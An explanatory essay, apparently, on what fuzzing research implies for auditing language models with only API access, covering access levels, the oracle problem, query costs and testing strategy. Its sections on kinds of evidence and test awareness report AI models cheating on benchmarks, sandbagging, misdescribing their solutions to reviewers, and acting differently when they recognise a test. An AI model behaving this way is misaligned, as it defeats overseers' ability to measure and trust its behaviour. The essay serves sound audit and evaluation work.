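# What fuzzing research implies about finding language model failures without weight access

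## Fuzzing and the levels of access to a program or a model

The companies behind the strongest language models, the systems that power chatbots and coding agents, run them on their own servers. Outsiders reach such a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They can send text and get text back, but they can't inspect the model's internals. Regulators, researchers and customers still want to know how the model fails, so they need to know which failures they can find through the API and which stay hidden without access to the internals.

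Fuzzing means testing a system by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Some fuzzers see only a program's inputs and outputs, some get a little information from inside it, and some analyse its code in full. Software testers have worked on this for almost forty years, so they have a much longer record than AI auditors of how much each level of access helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe auditors asking for more access and companies resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy. They add that auditors also depend on the number of queries and the computing power available to them, and can sometimes use more of one resource to make up for less of another. Outsiders tend to be short of several at once. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier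 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, external evaluators often get no view of a model's internals and have days rather than weeks to do the work.

### Miller's experiment and its reruns

Fuzzing dates from a stormy night in 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had dialled in to an office computer from home, and noise on the telephone line kept inserting stray characters into his commands. Such noise was normal at the time, but Miller was surprised that the stray characters made common programs crash. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from Miller's group, he offered the puzzle to a graduate class as a project, and one of the three teams that tried it succeeded.

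In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities across seven versions of the UNIX operating system. Their tool, called fuzz, only printed random characters, in streams of 1,000 to 100,000. A script fed the streams to editors, compilers, mail programs and other standard tools, then checked whether each had crashed. They tried only a single program on one version. On each of the other six, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung (appeared to loop forever). Some of these versions had already gone through commercial product testing.

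In testing, an oracle is the rule or tool that decides whether an output is a failure. Miller used a very crude one, which counted a crash or a hang as a failure and passed everything else. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* points out that a compiler would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin instead of compiled code. But because the rule was so crude, it worked for every program without anyone having to specify what that program should do.

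The Wisconsin group repeated the study several times. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, found that every comparable system had improved since the first study but still failed at significant rates. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), another chapter of the same textbook, gives the 1995 failure rates as 15% to 43% for commercial systems and 9% for Linux, which was then new. In 2006 the group made 7% of the command-line utilities on Apple's MacOS fail. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reported higher rates: 9 of 74 utilities crashed or hung on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%).

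These results don't prove that the software got worse, because both the set of utilities and the inputs had changed. The earlier studies never used inputs larger than 100 kilobytes, while the new one used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes. Three of the nine Linux failures and four of the twelve on MacOS needed inputs larger than the old maximum. Without them, the failure rate is 8% on Linux, about the same as in 1995, and 11% on MacOS. The results show more firmly that random characters and a crash check, applied with no knowledge of the programs, still found failures in widely used software after thirty years of better tools.

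### The loop

Nearly all fuzzers run the same loop. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, set it out as a general algorithm, which comes down to four steps:

1. Generate an input.
2. Run the target on it.
3. Let the oracle judge the result.
4. Keep or discard the input, then start again.

Miller's version hardly had the fourth step. The script saved crash-causing inputs for later debugging, but it generated each new stream independently of the last. Later fuzzers usually start from seeds, which are existing inputs such as a valid image file, and make new inputs by changing them slightly. A slightly damaged image file can get past a program's first format check and reach the code behind it, which purely random bytes rarely do.

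If a changed input triggers new behavior inside the program, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of seeds even if nothing crashed, and builds later inputs from it. The search accumulates progress this way, but only if the tester can detect the new behavior.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box fuzzing

A black-box fuzzer has access only to inputs and outputs. *Fuzzing* (Godefroid, 2020) gives a complete example in eleven lines of code. The fuzzer overwrites a few random bytes of a valid file, runs the application on the result and reports any crash.

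A grey-box fuzzer also gets partial information about what happens inside the program, which takes little compute to collect. The best-known example, AFL, adds small markers to the program that record which parts of the code an input ran (its coverage), and keeps the inputs that reach new parts.

A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's code. Microsoft's SAGE, for example, traces a single run and records the condition the input met at each branch. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses an equation solver to compute an input that will make the program take the other branch.

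Godefroid illustrates the difference between black-box and white-box fuzzing with a small example. A program reads a whole number x, adds 3, and fails if the result is 13. A black-box fuzzer that picks 32-bit numbers at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure on each attempt. A white-box fuzzer might start with x = 0, record that x + 3 was not 13, reverse that condition, and solve it to get x = 10, which triggers the failure on the second run. Coverage alone helps little because every wrong value of x runs the same code.

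The example makes white-box fuzzing look more effective than it is on real programs, which have enormous numbers of branches and conditions that are hard to solve. According to Manès and colleagues, grey-box fuzzers use approximate information so that they can run faster and test more inputs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) classes most of today's leading fuzzers as grey-box. It reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service built on such tools, has helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in over 1,000 open-source projects.

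SAGE is at least a partial exception to the claim in *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* that no fuzzer in common use is white-box. By Godefroid's account, it ran for over 1,000 machine-years at Microsoft and found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Testers typically ran it last, so full access let Microsoft, which had machines to spare, find bugs that the other methods had missed.

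### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors using the model's weights, which are billions of numbers learned during training. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they depend on the input, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next.

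At the end the model has a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and T is 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

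A chat works the same way. The provider's software joins the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence, with special markers between the turns, and the model continues it.

Training adjusts a model's weights step by step using gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a chosen score changes when the weights change slightly. The same calculation works for the input, where it shows which small changes to the embeddings would raise or lower the score.

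### The ladder of access to a model

*Text replies* are the lowest level of access, but this level covers more than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues still classify access as black-box when a company lets an evaluator read the model's written reasoning, switch off the safety filters around it, or query a version without safety training. Two auditors who both report "black-box access" may therefore have tested quite different things.

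The next level of access is *prefill and raw continuation*. With prefill, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. With raw continuation, the auditor omits the chat markers and sends plain text for the model to extend. The auditor still gets only text back in both cases, but controls more of the sequence.

*Token probabilities* are the first level of access that gives an auditor numbers from inside the model. In the example above, an auditor who sees only text would get the third token about once in eleven attempts and would need many attempts to estimate its probability. An API that returns probabilities gives that figure, 0.09, directly. Companies have a reason to withhold token probabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

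*Fine-tuning through an API* means that the auditor uploads examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the auditor queries the result. The auditor may still see only text, and that text is indirect evidence about the original model because it comes from a changed one.

*Activations and gradients* let the auditor examine the computation itself, without needing a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the company's servers but cannot copy the model's parameters.

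*Training data and documents* are somewhat separate from the other levels of access because they concern how the company built, tested and deployed the model. A company could share its internal test reports but let outsiders see only the model's text replies, or it could give deeper access to the model and withhold the reports.

### What "grey-box" means in each field

Writers on AI audits borrowed the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box from software testing, but they use grey-box differently. In fuzzing, it nearly always means that the fuzzer gets coverage feedback after every run and uses it to steer the next one. In the audit literature, it means that the auditor may see some of the internals, whether or not anything feeds back into a search. Audit papers also disagree about the term. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which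 is about investigating past incidents, uses it for a firm that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and tool records, but none of the model's internals.

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies | black-box | black-box | black-box |
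| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | not listed |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | white-box | grey-box | not listed |
| Full activations | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| System prompt and deployment settings | outside-the-box | separate category | grey-box |
| Training data | outside-the-box | separate category | white-box |

It is therefore hard to tell from the label "grey-box" alone what an auditor could do. For a language model, the closest match to grey-box access in fuzzing is access to token probabilities, a partial signal that comes back with every query and takes little compute to obtain. Access to full activations and gradients is closer to having a program's source code.

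### How a model differs from a program as a target

A language model's output is random, so it may fail on a prompt once and answer it properly the next time. Miller's fuzz tool, by contrast, could replay any stream of characters exactly, and a utility that crashed on a file would normally crash on it again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a provider can update a model without telling anyone, so a repeated test may send the same request to a different system.

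Models are also differentiable, so they have gradients. An ordinary program either takes a branch or does not, so in Godefroid's example x = 9 looks no closer to failure than x = 0. In a model, a slight change to an embedding shifts the logits by an amount that an auditor can calculate with access to the internals, but not from text alone.

Black-box access allows fewer tests of a model behind an API than of a program on the tester's own machine. A black-box fuzzer normally has the program there and can run a small parser many times a second. Godefroid lists quick tests and a state that resets after each one as requirements for fuzzing, and in 2020 still counted entire cloud services among the open challenges. A model behind an API is a cloud service. Requests cost money, replies can take seconds, and providers limit how many requests a customer may send. In their experiment on detecting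 lies, Goyal and colleagues gave the simulated auditor between 100 and 3,000 queries per language model, a number that a fuzzer on a small program can exceed within minutes.

Finally, a language model has no equivalent of a crash. The operating system detects when a UNIX utility crashes, but when a model invents a court case or gives dangerous advice, the API returns fluent text and reports a successful request. Most of the failures that matter in a model are wrong outputs like the Gettysburg Address example, which Miller's oracle was designed not to flag.

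## Deciding which failures the outputs can reveal

A tester can find an input that breaks a system and still miss the failure, because they have no way to recognise it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that decades of advances in generating inputs automatically don't help anyone check the outputs.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. Miller's crash check was nearly complete, since working programs seldom crash, but far from sound, because it passed every wrong answer a program gave without crashing.

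Most fuzzing still detects only crashes. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, read the code of 1,068 fuzz drivers from OSS-Fuzz. (A driver is the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the software under test.) They found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone, and only 18.9% checked whether the software worked correctly.

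### Making hidden faults visible in software

Many memory errors don't crash a program. A program that reads past the end of a block of memory may return whatever data comes next. Heartbleed, the flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that put servers' private keys at risk, was an error of this type.

Developers deal with this by compiling extra checks, called sanitizers, into the program. A sanitizer reports an error as soon as the program does something forbidden, even if the program would otherwise have kept running. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes one sanitizer that detects invalid memory accesses and others that detect the use of values the program never set, undefined operations, and conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time. Of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in the study, 14% had leaking the contents of memory as their main risk.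 A plain crash check would probably have missed many of those.

Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018), in *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, measured what happens on devices that lack such protections. They planted five types of memory bug in two widely used libraries and ran the same faulty code on a desktop Linux system, a router, an internet-connected camera and a circuit board with no operating system. The desktop system crashed every time. Of the ten combinations of bug and library, three made the board hang, two produced wrong results, and five left it running with corrupted memory and no visible effect.

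They then fuzzed the board's software. They made the fuzzer send bug-triggering inputs at a fixed rate so that the quality of the search wouldn't affect the comparison. After each input, the fuzzer compared the device's response with the expected one, and this check caught only two of the five bug types. When they ran the same software in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and monitored its memory accesses and function calls, they caught all five.

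Muench and colleagues designed the internal checks with these bugs in mind, so the perfect score somewhat overstates how well those checks work. The result for the output check is more useful to an auditor. That check missed three bug types even though the inputs that triggered them had already run, so a longer search would not have helped. Muench and colleagues add that outside testers often know too little about the hardware to build an emulator.

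### Comparing outputs when nobody knows the right answer

Testers can sometimes detect a wrong output without knowing the right one. In differential testing, they give the same input to two programs that should do the same job and investigate any difference in the outputs. For example, two compilers given the same source code should produce programs that behave identically. The method misses any error that both programs share.

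Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Qian and colleagues give the example of software that reads XML, a format for structured text. Adding a comment to a file should not change the structure the software extracts, and adding one attribute to an element should raise that element's attribute count by exactly one.

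A wrong expected relationship, however, produces false alarms. Qian and colleagues had language models propose 3,475 such relationships for ten software libraries, and 77.3% were applicable. The models then wrote 12,351 drivers to test them, but about half of the drivers failed validation. Nearly all the drivers that the researchers rejected after a trial run had crashed too often, which they took as a sign of false alarms.

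Metamorphic testing carries over well to language models. An auditor can send a model the same loan application under two names. If the decisions differ, that is evidence of bias, even if nobody can say what the right decision was. But the model's output is random, so a single pair of replies proves little. The auditor has to send each version many times and compare the approval rates.

Differential testing carries over less well to language models. Two companies' models don't follow a common specification, so they can disagree without either being wrong, and they may share errors if they were trained on similar text. The method is more useful for comparing a model with an earlier version, for instance to detect an unannounced update.

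### Four kinds of evidence

What an auditor needs in order to catch a failure depends on where the evidence is.

| Where the evidence is | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| In a single reply | The model tells a user with chest pain to sleep it off | A person or program able to judge the reply |
| In the difference between replies | Loan decisions change with the applicant's name | Matched requests, each sent many times |
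| In facts outside the model | The model cites a court case that does not exist | A database, a log or an expert to check against |
| In no reply given under test | The model sabotages code, but only when nothing suggests a test | Tests it can't tell from real use, or evidence other than its replies |

The boundaries depend partly on the auditor. A doctor may see at once that a dosage is wrong, while a layperson would have to look it up.

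Checks against outside facts matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent can reach a correct answer by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The benchmark counted a task as passed if the model submitted the right answer. The researchers audited the records of individual runs and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

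Two earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The first figure has a different denominator, so the gap partly reflects how people counted. An auditor with only API access can still do this kind of check by supplying the agent's tools and recording how the agent uses them.

The hardest failures for an API-only audit to find are those that appear in none of the replies it tests. Some need a trigger that the auditor never happens to send. Sandbagging is also hard to detect from replies alone, as researchers found in an audit game built around it, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test.

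### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

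A model that correctly identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore measures both how well a model can identify tests when asked and how often it mentions being tested unprompted. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's figures for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified test settings 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who only searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of being tested would have concluded that test awareness was falling.

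There is less evidence on whether models act on this recognition, and it is more mixed. In November 2026 peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). These tentative results come from a couple of days' work and cover one added line in one environment. But the experiment is a metamorphic test that needs only text access, so other auditors could easily repeat it on more tasks.

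Anthropic has looked for the same effect with tools that read a model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which these tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Without those, nobody can correct the safety results for the effect.

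Test awareness could bias a safety test in either direction. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed signs of test awareness by changing the model's activations. In some scenarios the model then became more likely to take harmful actions, so the ordinary test had made it look safer than it was. But according to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models may also comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem unlikely, in which case a test would overstate the danger.

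The effect may also be small in some models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. That study covers only awareness that a model puts into words. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams worked with a model organism trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled its reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. A 7.0% gap in its use of type hints remained, and in a second model the gap was 65.3%.

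An auditor can vary the signs of testing, as peralice did, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But it may behave the same way in both versions if it recognises both as tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* warns that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

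Access to the internals doesn't reliably solve this yet. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted it reliably.

### When the judge is wrong

Even when a single reply is enough to show a failure, auditors can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they often have a second language model judge them. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a real failure, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of the good replies. Among 10,000 replies, it will flag the one real failure and about 100 good ones.

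More generally, if failures occur at rate p, and the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of good replies, the proportion of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

With p = 0.0001, s = 1 and f = 0.01, this comes to about 1%. An auditor who reported the raw flags as failures would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold. Crash checks largely avoid this problem because their f is close to zero, which is one reason fuzzers can run millions of inputs without overwhelming their users with false alarms.

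Running the judge again helps if its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one pass doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. The table assumes independent errors and a more realistic judge that catches 80% of real failures on each pass.

| Rule | Real failures caught | False alarms per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 80% | 100 |
| Flagged both times out of two | 64% | 1 |
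| Flagged at least twice out of three | 90% | 3 |

Judging each reply three times and taking the majority verdict improves both figures, but requires three times as many judgments. Barr and colleagues note that repeated sampling of an unreliable oracle can give any desired level of confidence, but only if the oracle is right clearly more than half the time on the case being judged. A language model judge may not meet that condition for some kinds of reply. For example, it might flag every crime story that mentions poison. If half of the 100 false alarms are of this sort, 50 will remain however often the auditor repeats the question. A search guided by the judge's flags will make the problem worse, because it will collect the replies that the judge wrongly flags.

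Human reviewers can remove many of these persistent errors. Checking 101 flagged replies at two minutes each takes about three and a half hours for each real failure, which is practical for a handful of failures but not for thousands. Reviewers also make mistakes. When automatic graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed the runs and at first suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's account of its work looked honest. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

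Reviewing the flagged replies also won't find failures that the judge passed. If about one in 10,000 replies is a failure and the judge misses 20% of failures, the missed failures make up about one in 50,000 replies, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies has only about a 2% chance of containing one. It takes less work to give the judge replies that people have already confirmed as failures and count how many it misses.

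## Estimating how many queries an unguided search needs

Even with a perfect oracle, an auditor can catch a failure only if it occurs during the test. An unguided search draws each query at random, regardless of earlier replies. If each query has the same probability p of producing the failure, the auditor needs 1/p queries on average to see it once.

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, derive this in a few lines. Call the average number of queries E. With probability p, the first query produces the failure and the search ends. Otherwise the auditor has spent one query and still needs E more on average. So

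$$E = p + (1-p)(E+1), \quad\text{which gives}\quad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

The actual number varies widely around this average. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 queries, an auditor who runs 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

### A program that crashes on one input

In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a project that presents software engineering research to programmers, Marcel Böhme compared the main kinds of fuzzing on a tiny program. The program reads four characters, compares them one at a time with "bad!", and stops at the first mismatch. It crashes if all four match.

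Four of the program's five paths end at a mismatch, and the other ends in the crash. A white-box fuzzer can compute one input for each path. If it tries the paths in random order, the crashing one is equally likely to be in any position, so the fuzzer needs three inputs on average.

A black-box fuzzer that picks all four characters at random has 256 options for each. Each input has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of being "bad!", so the fuzzer needs about 4.3 billion inputs on average.

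A black-box fuzzer needs far fewer inputs when it starts from a good seed. Suppose the input that triggers the failure is "bad!" and the fuzzer makes each input by replacing one randomly chosen character of "bad?" with a random one. It picks the last position a quarter of the time and the exclamation mark one time in 256, so it needs 4 × 256 = 1,024 inputs on average. If it always starts from "good" instead, a single change can never produce "bad!", because "good" has no character in the right place.

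A grey-box fuzzer can start from any random input, because it builds its own seeds. An input that begins with b gets past the first check and runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. Finding such an input takes 1,024 attempts on average. The fuzzer then has two seeds, and only the newer one can become "ba" plus two other characters through a single change. If the fuzzer picks between its seeds at random, the wait doubles to 2,048. With three seeds it is 3,072, and with four it is 4,096. The total is

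$$1{,}024 \times (1+2+3+4) = 10{,}240$$

The number of inputs needed also depends on how the fuzzer divides its effort between seeds. Böhme and colleagues calculate that it would need about 4,000 inputs if it worked only on the newest seed, and about 262,000 if it generated a fixed 65,536 inputs from each seed before moving on.

### The price of a query

Böhme's machine ran 4 billion inputs in 6.3 seconds, so even the crudest method found the crash almost at once. A hundred machines would take 63 milliseconds. (Extra machines shorten the wait for a given bug in proportion, although finding new bugs at a steady rate takes exponentially more of them.)

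An auditor who sends 10 queries a second through an API would need over 13 years to send 4.3 billion queries. At the same rate, the 10,240 queries of the coverage-guided search would take 17 minutes.

The cost of queries matters as much as the time they take. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for batch requests. At full price, a 100-token prompt with a 500-token reply costs about one cent.

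| Method | Average inputs | Time at 10 queries a second | Cost at 1 cent a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path analysis | 3 | under a second, plus the analysis | 3 cents, plus the analysis |
| Changes to the seed "bad?" | 1,024 | under 2 minutes | $10 |
| Coverage guidance | 10,240 | 17 minutes | $100 |
| Random characters | 4.3 billion | over 13 years | $43 million |

Ten queries a second is a realistic rate. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on the highest standard tier can send Opus 5.5 up to 13,000 requests a minute, or more than 200 a second, but they can spend only $200,000 a month. At a cent per query, that buys 20 million queries, or fewer than eight a second around the clock. Auditors who want more have to negotiate.

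Slow queries also change which method is fastest. Böhme gives a time of 150 microseconds for the coverage-guided search, though it would be nearer 15 if it ran inputs as fast as the random search. Path analysis needs only three inputs, but it would be slower than the coverage-guided search if it spent more than 50 microseconds computing each one. If every run of the program took a tenth of a second, as it might through an API, path analysis could spend more than five minutes on each input and finish first.

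### Random prompts and random replies

In Böhme's program all the randomness comes from the input, but a language model can also give different replies to the same prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources of randomness by giving each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour being studied. If an auditor draws a new prompt for each query, p is the average elicitation probability over all the prompts they might draw.

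Two models can both have a p of 1 in 10,000 and still behve differently. Model A fails on one reply in 10,000 whatever the prompt, while model B fails every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. An auditor who keeps sending new prompts will need 10,000 queries on average to find a failure in either model. Repeating a single prompt works just as well on model A but is nearly useless on model B, because the auditor has almost certainly picked a harmless prompt. Once the auditor has found a failure, resending the prompt reproduces it immediately on model B. On model A, this takes another 10,000 queries on average, so the auditor may struggle to convince the company that the failure was real.

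Many real failures probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts had elicitation probabilities that were below 1% but not zero, even among requests that the model usually refused. Suppose 1% of prompts can produce a failure, and each of those does so in 1% of replies. With 10,000 queries, an auditor has three options:

- 10,000 different prompts, sent once each, give a 63% chance of seeing a failure.
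- 100 prompts, sent 100 times each, give a 47% chance.
- One prompt, sent 10,000 times, gives a 1% chance.

For a fixed number of queries drawn from the same pool of prompts, sending a new prompt each time is at least as likely to catch a first failure as repeating prompts. Auditors need repetition to measure rates, such as how often a model approves a loan application under each of two names, or how reliably a known prompt triggers a failure.

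Companies face the same arithmetic at a much larger scale. If n users each send one prompt, and prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Jones and colleagues note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million queries. A billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 such failures.

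### Dividing the inputs into classes

To search more systematically than random sampling does, an auditor could list 25 topics and test the model on each. Software testers call this partition testing. It had a much better reputation than random testing until Duran and Ntafos compared the two in 1984 and found them almost equally good at finding failures. Hamlet and Taylor thought this result so counterintuitive that they varied the assumptions in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) to see whether it held.

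Their simplest model shows how little dividing inputs into classes can gain over random testing. It assumes K classes that random inputs hit equally often, with every input in one class failing and all other inputs working. One test per class is certain to find the failure. K random tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, which is about 37% when K is large, so they find it about 63% of the time. Even a perfect division into classes therefore improves the chance of finding the failure by a factor of only about 1.6.

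They also simulated less perfect classes. In the case they took from Duran and Ntafos, each of 25 classes had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input and otherwise failed on less than 5% of inputs. In one set of trials, testing each class once found a failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. Random testing would match that 75% with 32 tests. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as testing by class in every variation of this model they tried.

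This seems to contradict Böhme's example, where dividing the inputs by path cut the number of tests from 4.3 billion to three. The results differ because path analysis devotes one test in five to a class that random inputs hit once in 4.3 billion tries, whereas Hamlet and Taylor's simulated classes were all fairly easy to hit. When they made the failure-prone classes harder to hit at random, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell as low as 77%. They concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts extra tests where failures are likely. Making the classes more uniform mattered much less.

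Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, such as code written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project. An auditor of a language model could send more queries on topics where an earlier version failed. Spreading the same number of queries evenly over a list of topics will probably find few additional failures, although it will make the audit look more thorough.

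Choosing input classes carefully doesn't make a test run with no failures much more convincing either. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that it takes about 4.6 million successful tests, drawn from ordinary use, to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs.

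### How much analysis is worth paying for

A tester with access to the internals can look for better classes, but the analysis takes time that a random tester could spend running more tests. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) work out how long each analysed test can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

The analysis divides a program's inputs into k regions. Within a region, either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. A random tester picks every input with equal probability and takes 1 unit of time per test. A systematic tester picks an input from a region it hasn't tried yet and takes c units. Both times include running the program and judging the output. A tester reaches confidence x when the regions it has tested contain a share x of all inputs.

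Random testing starts fast but slows down because it increasingly hits regions it has already covered. With 100 regions of equal size and c = 2, the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and the systematic tester 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and the systematic tester is ahead from then on.

For regions of any size, random testing reaches confidence x sooner, on average, whenever

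$$c > \frac{1}{ex - ex^2}$$

where e is about 2.718. A shorter argument than Böhme and Paul's own proof gives the same bound:

1. The systematic tester has to hit kx regions on average, which costs ckx.
2. After n random tests, a region containing a share p of the inputs remains unhit with probability at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. On average, it therefore adds at most pe⁻ⁿᵖ to the share of inputs not yet covered.
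3. That amount is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). All k regions together add at most k/(en).
4. The random tester has reached confidence x once the uncovered share is down to 1 − x, which takes at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. This is less than ckx whenever c is above the bound.

The bound is 4.09 for 90% confidence and 37 for 99%. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is not worth running for 90% confidence.

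Above the bound, random testing is more efficient on every program, but below it systematic testing can still be less efficient. With regions of equal size, the two break even when a systematic test takes only about 2.6 times as long as a random one for 90% confidence, or 4.65 times as long for 99%. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, which used four distributions of region sizes, the break-even ratio for 99% confidence never rose above 7.

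Confidence in this sense is also a poor indicator of whether rare failures remain. In the "bad!" program, 255 of every 256 possible inputs start with something other than b and follow the same path. If each path counts as a region, a single random test will usually give more than 99% confidence without finding the crash.

Böhme and Paul therefore also compare how many errors each tester finds in a fixed time, and the systematic tester has the advantage when regions are small. In one simulation, most regions contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and systematic testing could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many. This comparison is the more relevant one for an auditor looking for rare model failures.

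### Why the bound does not carry over to models

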